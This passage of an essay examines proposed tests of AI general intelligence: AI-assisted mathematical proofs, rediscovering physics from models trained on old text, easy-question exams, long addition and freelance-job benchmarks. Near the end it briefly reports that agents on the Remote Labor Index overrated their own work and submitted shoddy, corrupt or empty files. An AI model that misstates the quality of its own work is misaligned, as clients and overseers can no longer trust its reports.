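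People still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to it. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. Later versions will probably fill the gaps. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last.

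This makes it hard to judge whether the proof needed new concepts. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. His first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetrical functions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. So far the proof seems more like a new connection than a new kind of mathematics, though its chain of theta lifts may turn out to be more than a new connection.

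It is an open question whether a test of intelligence should depend on anyone understanding the proof. When a person proves a theorem, we assume that they understand the proof, just as we assume that someone who passes the bar exam can follow a conversation. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that they are less useful as a proxy when a machine can produce them without understanding. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs.

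An examiner could ask a system to explain its proof to graduate students, then check whether they can use the method on a new problem. The students might fail because the system taught the proof badly rather than because it didn't understand it, but it would be hard for the system to teach them successfully without a fairly deep grasp of the argument.

Tao (2026) raised a related worry on Mastodon in early September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. He wrote that the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting, and he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. By that standard, a proof succeeds only if it helps people or machines solve later problems.

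### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution that people could follow much sooner. A linear transformation moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the transformation never moves a point out of it. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that in finitely many dimensions every linear transformation over the complex numbers has an invariant line, which helps mathematicians break the transformation into simpler pieces.

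Rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves every line through the origin in the real plane, but if we allow complex numbers, the line through $(1, -i)$ is invariant. The rotation sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so it sends $(1, -i)$ to $(i, 1)$, which is $i$ times $(1, -i)$.

The open question concerned Hilbert space, where a point can be an endless list of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Consider the transformation that moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero in front:

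$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) \mapsto (0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

This transformation has no invariant line, but it turns every list that starts with zero into another list that starts with zero, so these lists form an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded transformation, meaning one that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

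Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Its counterexample is a transformation built from many small blocks that shift entries and interact with one another. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic credits the paper and the Lean proof to an internal Claude model, while its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the proof, which has only 3,753 lines of Lean, and three checkers accepted it. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation.

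The model had useful precedents. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed transformations of this kind on Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but may lack angles. Neither solved the problem for Hilbert space, and in 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that no counterexample exists there. Repeating the most relevant recent literature would have produced the wrong answer, so this case is good evidence that the model did not rely on recall.

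Compared with the Riemann proof, it is also better evidence that a model can complete an argument without a mathematician guiding it. But we can't know from the credit for the proof how many other problems the model had tried.

### Counterexamples and conjectures people believed

The invariant subspace result resembles two from earlier in the year, which also showed that a long-standing conjecture was false.

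In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The question is how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 100 by 100 square grid has 10,000 points and 19,800 pairs of neighbours, or about two pairs per point. If we shrink the grid until five steps make one unit, a point away from the edges has 12 points one unit away, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$ also allows diagonal pairs. That gives about six pairs per point. Larger grids with well-chosen distances slowly raise this number, but Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Disproving this means finding arrangements where it grows at least as fast as some fixed power, even one as small as $n^{0.01}$.

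In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns transformations made of polynomials, such as the one that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$. Another polynomial transformation, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y - x^2)$, reverses it. The conjecture was that a polynomial reverse always exists if the transformation's Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. A counterexample is a set of polynomials that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, and anyone can check one with algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem to Alpöge.

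Mathematicians who believe a conjecture may spend most of their time trying to prove it. If so, a model can do well at finding counterexamples by searching where few people have looked. This takes skill because the search space is enormous, but a famous false conjecture could still be easier for a model to resolve than an obscure true one. How hard a problem looks may therefore be a misleading guide to the ability of a model that solves it.

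### Problems chosen in advance

The safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the worry about selection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The worry was that AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to suit it.

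He is right that nobody chose the hypothesis as a milestone after seeing the result. Most forecasters did not expect it to be solved so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. But one success on a problem named in advance isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

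In October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes, whom Torres cites. The single-prompt results didn't involve months of expert steering of the kind Alpöge provided. But successes alone don't show how reliable the model was, because we would also need the number of problems OpenAI tried. Even the number of successes depends on how one counts, since Williams gives 706 significant results and Kakaes 377.

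The solution is for someone else to fix the list before the attempt and count every problem on it. First Proof and *FrontierMath Erdős* both do this, and GPT-6 Astra's results on them were very different:

| | First Proof, October round | *FrontierMath Erdős* |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 | 68 |
| Had anyone solved them? | Yes, privately | No |
| Solved by Astra | 7 | About 2 |
| Plausible success rate (95% interval) | 35% to 93% | 0.4% to 10% |
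| Cost | $36 in total | Up to $300 per problem |

Even with so few problems, the two ranges are far apart. One reason is that First Proof used only problems its contributors had already solved, with unpublished solutions that were kept short. Open problems are biased toward difficulty, because the easier ones tend to get solved and leave the list. A very able system could therefore still score low on them, and most professional mathematicians would presumably solve none if given 68 of them and a few days.

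Costs vary just as widely. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, according to the newsletter that published Williams's article. A result at that price shows what a company can achieve with a model and a large budget, whereas an ordinary user could get the First Proof results for the price of a meal.

### Broad ability or exact feedback

Some people take solved research problems as evidence of broad ability. To prove something new, a system has to plan, remember what it has tried, explore alternatives and notice when an unexpected result is useful. The August attempt involved all of these, and its improved bound came from a project aimed at something else.

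Others answer that mathematics gives unusually exact feedback, which can make up for poor judgement. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a perfect checker will identify it. If the checker instead wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect proofs, it will accept, on average, about 50 incorrect proofs along with 5 correct ones, so only one in eleven accepted proofs is correct. Someone planning a wedding doesn't have even that accurate a checker and can hold the wedding only once.

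Williams accepts that the skills behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which alarms him because that includes making AI better at building AI. An AI's abilities could therefore be narrower than human intelligence and still be extremely dangerous.

The argument about feedback invites a comparison with chess. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. They quote Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, calling OpenAI's result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

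Mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules and a definite way to win. But a chess player can choose only from the legal moves, while a mathematician can invent definitions, prove intermediate results or borrow a method from another field. Claude is also much more general than Deep Blue, but we know this from its other work, and the proof adds little evidence of it.

The closest thing to a direct test of transfer is in physics. Ansari and colleagues applied methods that had succeeded in mathematics to several open physics problems and fully solved none of them. This is evidence against easy transfer, even to a neighbouring subject, but the sample is small and the physics problems may have been harder.

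Apparent failures of transfer can also come from how a model is tested. GPT-5.6 Sol looked brilliant at mathematics but unable to learn a simple game, and the ARC-AGI-3 harness caused much of its trouble with the game.

A better experiment would give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and another copy the same amount of training on something unrelated. Both copies would then attempt tasks with slow or unreliable feedback, such as choosing a research question, diagnosing a failing business or planning an event, and people would judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the copy trained in mathematics did better on those tasks too, its success with theorems would be much stronger evidence of general ability.

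## Rediscovering past scientific theories

In the Einstein test, an examiner trains a system only on what people knew before a chosen date, then checks whether it reaches a theory that people found later. Unlike someone proving a stated theorem, a physicist with a new theory often has to find the question too, and may wait years to learn whether the theory is right. The test avoids this wait by using a theory that is already known.

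### A cutoff date and a target

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*, describes this as his proposed test for general AI. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes another version, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the model must rediscover special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

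A fuller proposal from May 2026 gives the test a procedure:

1. The developers show the examiners how their system works and how they train it.
2. A committee of experts picks a breakthrough and supplies everything people knew before it.
3. The examiners describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without pointing to the facts that later turned out to be crucial.
4. The system can ask for experiments. The experts provide the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. If not, the system can design its own experiment, which the experts then have to carry out.

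The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory or goes beyond it. The proposal does not specify how long a system may take or how many breakthroughs it must rediscover.

Formal equivalence is a poor standard for special relativity, because the main equations came before the theory. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published a formula for time in a moving system:

$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

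Here $x$ and $t$ are the place and time of an event for a stationary observer, $v$ is the speed of the moving system, and $c$ is the speed of light. If a clock moves at 60% of the speed of light, $t'$ advances by 8 seconds for every 10 seconds of $t$. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that earlier physicists treated $t'$ as a fiction, whereas Einstein said it was simply time. A model trained on text up to 1904 could therefore copy the right formula without rediscovering the theory. The examiner should also ask the model what a moving clock would show.

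Hassabis's 1911 cutoff has a similar problem. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would not feel their own weight. This led him to the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. He published it that year, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have seen it. The model would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which took Einstein until 1915, but testing whether it could come up with the principle itself requires an earlier cutoff.

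### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to rediscover quantum theory and both theories of relativity. He prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to 张, the model mostly failed, and it often imitated the wording of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related. In one of its better answers, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses.

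That sounds like Einstein's explanation from 1905, in which light delivers its energy in packets, except that Einstein's packets carry different amounts of energy depending on the light's colour. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 electronvolts and a packet of red light about 1.8, while freeing an electron from potassium takes about 2.3. This is why even dim violet light frees electrons from potassium, while bright red light doesn't. Pulses alone don't explain this, and the model may not have invented them, since the physicist George Stokes had explained X-rays in 1897 as a succession of pulses in the ether, the substance that physicists then believed carried light.

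*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives more detail about how a larger model was made. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. To teach it to hold a conversation, its developers first used questions and answers based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

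Talkie can't take either of Hassabis's tests, because relativity was already famous by 1930. Its builders suggest later targets, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. The tests they report are more modest:

- **Later events.** They measured how much nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events surprised the model. The unit is bits per byte, and a byte is roughly a letter. A letter that the model thought had a 50% chance of coming next counts as one bit, and a letter with a 25% chance counts as two. Events after 1930 surprised it more, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.
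- **Programming.** The model saw a few examples of programs in Python, a modern language, and had 100 attempts at each new problem. One correct attempt was enough. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a program that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the program that moves them back by changing a plus to a minus.
- **Ordinary benchmarks.** They compared Talkie with a twin trained on web text with the same amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but the gap roughly halved when they removed questions that made no sense in 1930.

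The programming test comes closest to requiring something new, since Python did not exist in 1930. However, the examples supplied most of the idea, so the test is better evidence of learning from context than of discovery.

### Leaks, scarce text and helpful prompts

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. A library may list a modern reprint under the original publication date, or an old book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for such text, but Talkie could still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

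Even a very small amount of text from after the cutoff could invalidate an Einstein test, because one sentence is enough to reveal the equivalence principle. If one token in 100,000 of Talkie's training text came from after the cutoff, the text would contain 2.6 million such tokens, about as many as in twenty novels.

The tools that process the text can also let in modern knowledge. Newer software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many mistakes that models trained on its output reach only 30% of the performance they would get from human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raises this to 70%. Using a modern model as a judge during training can also affect a model's style, and an earlier version of Talkie trained this way responded in listicles.

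Old text is also scarce, which keeps the models weak. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the models that now prove theorems. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text, and an English-only collection would lack Einstein's papers and much of the physics he read, which were in German. Other projects are smaller. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a 340-million-parameter model on text up to 1900 for about $80, and lists a 7-billion-parameter model labelled 1913.

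The only models so far that don't already know about relativity are weak, so Hla's results are poor evidence about what language models in general can do.

Another difficulty is that Hla gave his model Einstein's elevator thought experiment along with the observations. In it, a person in a closed elevator drops an apple and can't tell whether gravity is pulling it down or the elevator is accelerating upwards. This is most of the equivalence principle, so a correct answer would have earned the model little credit. Its failure despite such a large hint counts more heavily against it.

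Even a list of observations can be a hint. Physicists around 1900 had many puzzles to choose from, and an examiner who mentions only the photoelectric effect has told the model where to look. A fairer test would include some dead ends, such as N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that a French physicist reported in 1903.

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) tests modern models instead. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, so that a model can't just recall the answer. But this may not be enough, because a model could easily recognise Einstein's work in a puzzle about a sealed box and a falling apple.

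Discoveries that scientists have made but not yet published are a better test of a strong model. In one microbiology project, an AI system given only introductory information reached a hypothesis that matched the researchers' unpublished findings. Such discoveries are usually much smaller than relativity, but there are many more of them.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Simulated data avoids leaks altogether. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on the positions of simulated planets. They wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits well also discovers the law of gravity behind them.

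The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a model that had already found something like Newton's law should have needed only a few examples. The researchers then used a program to search for formulas that fit the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample. In the formulas below, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

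| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Sample 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model that saw only positions. Heavy and light planets follow almost the same orbit around a sun, so the positions reveal very little about a planet's mass, and the force depends on that mass. The researchers also rounded the positions on each axis to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. For a planet like the Earth, gravity changes the planet's movement from one week to the next by about the same amount, so the rounding can easily hide the effect.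 Still, a model that couldn't tell the masses apart should at least have found that the force weakens with distance.

Nobody has fully explained the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the reason as unclear and investigates it. The model's design probably matters. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built into it, did recover the law of gravity from orbits.

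The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't automatically produce a simple law. It is much weaker evidence about whether a language model could find one, because this model was not trained on text or instructed to look for a law, whereas Newton was looking for one. A current language model with a code interpreter could run the same formula search as the researchers, although it would also have memorized Newton's answer.

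### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't make the kind of discovery Einstein made. He uses three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction applies a rule. Rain makes the street wet and it is raining, so the street is wet.
- Induction finds a rule from many cases. The street has been wet every time it rained, so rain makes streets wet.
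- Abduction guesses an explanation. The street is wet, so perhaps it rained.

In Zahavy's view, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but neither kind of reasoning could have produced general relativity. Deduction needs premises, and Einstein had to invent his. Induction needs data that the old theory doesn't fit, and there was hardly any. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than the theory predicted. Astronomers had blamed this on an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan.

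A system that only tries to reduce its prediction errors would have little reason to replace such a successful theory and could patch it instead. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. With this change, Mercury's orbit turns by a further $\pi \times 0.00000016$, or about $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ radians, each time the planet completes it. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 seconds of arc, which is almost exactly the discrepancy. General relativity also gives 43, without a number chosen to fit. The two theories fit Mercury's orbit equally well, although the Moon's motion later ruled out Hall's.

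Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, the step from experience to new axioms, and that he made this step by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of it because they have no senses. He thinks that models which can act inside realistic simulated worlds might eventually be able to do it.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started from Einstein's physical assumptions. He also thinks a model could notice by itself that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations. The most important of Einstein's assumptions was in print by 1907, so even if Zahavy is right about the jump, a strong enough model might pass Hassabis's 1911 version of the test.

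Zahavy's claim that models can't do abduction is hard to defend now. He says that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap because they give too few examples for induction, and AI systems have since solved most of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and finished the ARC-AGI-3 games. Abduction is not especially rare among people either. It led astronomers to discover Neptune in 1846 and later to propose Vulcan. Einstein's work was harder because he questioned the basic assumptions of a theory that worked.

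Zahavy's argument is more convincing if it covers only this harder step, but there is little evidence about that step. Hla's model failed, but a model that weak would probably have failed whether or not Zahavy is right. Mathematics has produced more encouraging results. According to 张, Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Zahavy limits his proposal about sensory simulation to the physical sciences, so successes in mathematics don't refute it.

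The link to physical sensation is the weakest part of the argument. It rests largely on Einstein's own account of how he thought, and one person's method isn't evidence that no other method works. Einstein also had more evidence to work from than Zahavy suggests. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, which was a coincidence under Newton's theory. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences as well as errors would have had a reason to investigate. Mullainathan similarly proposes judging AI systems by how simple their theories are, how much they explain and how well they predict.

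### Almost nobody would pass

Physicists all over Europe could read the journals Einstein read, and only he came up with general relativity. The mathematician David Hilbert was racing him to the equations by the end, but Einstein had already spent years developing the ideas behind them. If failing the Einstein test ruled out general intelligence, almost every human who has ever lived would lack it.

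Einstein himself needed eight years and a good deal of help to develop general relativity. His friend Marcel Grossmann helped with the mathematics, and by 1913 they had come very close to the right equations. They rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields, so Einstein would have failed a rediscovery test that ended in 1914.

Passing this test would be strong evidence that a system can do science as creatively as the best people, as long as nothing about the theory had leaked to it. A system that fails could still meet the learnability standard, because physics students learn general relativity from textbooks every year and hardly any of them could have invented it.

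Easier discoveries would make a more useful test. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus. Examiners could start with lesser discoveries that many people made independently and work up to those that only one person made. For the more obscure discoveries, they could also measure a human baseline by giving the same background material to students who had never heard of the answer.

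## Simple questions and paid work

Almost nobody could pass the Einstein test, but examiners can also use questions that nearly anyone can answer, or the ordinary work people do for a living. We can safely assume that a person who solves FrontierMath problems can also count the mugs on a table and could learn some job, but with a machine we have to test these abilities directly.

### Questions that are easy for people

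Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Others use only text, for example asking the model to reorder a string of letters.

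The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but keep the same task. Every model answered each question six times. The strictest score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from each question's six, 16 answers in all, are all correct. If a model answers three of the questions perfectly and slips once in six on the fourth, it gets only 33% for the family:

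$$\binom{5}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. Here are four of the 18 models, including the one that came last:

| Model | Single try | Strict score | Strict, maths and rule-following | Strict, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
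| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but use it inconsistently, because in nearly every family they get at least one of the 16 answers right. This test of ability is lenient, since a model could fail one of the four questions every time and still pass. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors seem to be mostly repeated failures of this kind rather than random slips. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so most of its errors came from the same dozen or so questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right.

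We can't conclude from the strict score that models are less reliable than people, because no person took the test that way. Four people tried each original question once, with pen and paper, and were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try. If mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only $0.908^{16}$, or 21%, of the time. Real people would probably do better, partly because they would remember their earlier answers.

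### Questions chosen because a model failed

How the researchers chose the questions also limits what the scores show. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable system.

The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail at everyday questions. If a model gets one easy question in a thousand wrong, a researcher could try 100,000 questions, keep the hundred or so it missed, and have an exam on which that model does terribly. This selection bias is weaker for models released after the questions were collected, as 16 of the 18 were, but new models often share weaknesses with old ones. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

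The comparison also favors people, since the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of the four people solved. One could build an exam that favors models by choosing questions that some people miss and most models get right. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Three of the four people also named a real treaty in answer to a question about an event that never happened.

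The exam is still good evidence that these failures exist, and that a system near the top in mathematics can miscount objects in a picture.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and rule-following but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

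Text-only questions are more useful than picture questions for judging general intelligence, since a blind mathematician would fail every picture question and still be intelligent. The top nine models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on the text-only questions. Some of the rarer errors are more worrying than misreading pictures, because a system that relied too much on memory would make them. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that the examiners had changed.

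### Adding long numbers

Typed addition problems test arithmetic without requiring vision. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add pairs of random numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 pairs of each length. Every model that didn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake explained most of the errors:

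- **Misalignment.** The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. A model that shifts the second number one place to the right is really adding 5,555,550 and 123,456, so it answers 5,679,006.
- **Carrying.** In 10 + 19, the right-hand column adds up to 9, so there is nothing to carry and the answer is 29. A model that carries a one anyway answers 39. Models also failed to carry when a column added up to exactly 10.

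Together these accounted for 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. Some of the misalignment probably comes from how models receive numbers. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with any left over in a shorter group at the end. Unlike a child who has learned to add, it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

The carrying errors looked largely like independent slips. About a fifth of columns are borderline cases, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 of them. A model that slipped on 2% of these columns would get about 74% ($0.98^{15}$) of such sums right. The apparent independence of the errors suggests that the models have something close to the right method but don't carry it out reliably.

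A code interpreter prevents most of these errors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to one, it usually wrote a short program, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly. It is less clear whether newer models still need the tool, because Bie and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on maths and rule-following in *Humanity's First Exam* without tools, which is encouraging, but the arithmetic there is much simpler than adding 80-digit numbers.

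Bie and colleagues suggest that an intelligent system should be able to add without specialised tools. Accountants use spreadsheets, so this is a strange test of what work a system can do. It makes more sense under the learnability standard. Children learn one procedure from a modest number of examples and can then apply it to numbers of any length, slowly and with some mistakes. GPT-5 must have been trained on far more sums than any child sees, and it still hadn't learned to do this reliably. The size of the gap is uncertain without a human baseline, since people adding 80-digit numbers by hand would make mistakes too.

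### Jobs as a test of intelligence

Nils Nilsson's 2005 employment test uses jobs instead of questions, measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A company could raise that fraction by building a separate program for each job, which would produce something like MIRI's Kludge AI. Nilsson argued instead for building systems that people could teach, much as employers train new staff.

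OpenAI's charter sets a similar standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is closer to what investors and workers care about than any examination, but it is vague in ways that could determine whether a system qualifies. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn. "Systems" could mean one system that does everything or thousands of specialised ones.

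The standard also changes with the economy. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and tractors and combine harvesters now outperform people at much of that work, though nobody considers these machines intelligent. The work that is valuable today is partly what earlier machines couldn't do, and a system that did all of it cheaply would lower its price. Raising one's own children is unpaid, so it may not count, although it takes a good deal of intelligence. Physical jobs such as plumbing raise the same difficulty as the coffee test.

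Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, proposed the Turing-AGI test in early 2026. It works like this:

1. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and a video-call program.
2. A judge designs several days of work. It might begin with training as a call-centre operator.
3. The subject then does the job, taking calls and receiving feedback along the way.
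4. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as the skilled person.

Developers can't train on the test items because the judge designs the job, and the test gives some credit for learning because training comes first. It is probably the closest of these proposals to the learnability standard. But a model may already know most of what a call-centre operator needs, so the training days might make no difference. The judge could deal with this by inventing a company with unusual products and rules, and by measuring the subject's performance before and after training. One job would also be too few, so several judges should independently design jobs in different fields.

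### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed, in areas such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished work. A typical project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

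An AI system gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The main score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

The best system scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025, or about six acceptable projects. Tech Brew (2025) reported that agents submitted corrupt or empty files, skipped parts of the instructions or produced shoddy work. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or nearly a hundred acceptable projects,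 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise up to July came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. Agents had overrated their own work, and the critic improved the results.

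One project called for a 3D model and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image from an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model that didn't match it. An evaluator has to open the model to see these faults. An automated judge often missed such faults and accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators had accepted 6.3%.

AI systems were no less successful on projects that took people longer. Some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours took the systems minutes, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Both tasks depend heavily on hearing, timing and operating software, so failing them is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

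### Which freelancer sets the standard

The human score on the Remote Labor Index is 100% by definition, because the professional's work is the standard. But each professional worked in their own field. The projects cover 23 categories. If they were spread evenly, a freelancer who could do every project in one category and none in the others would score about 4%. Versatile people would score higher, but very few could produce architectural drawings, an animated advertisement and a piece of music that clients would pay for.

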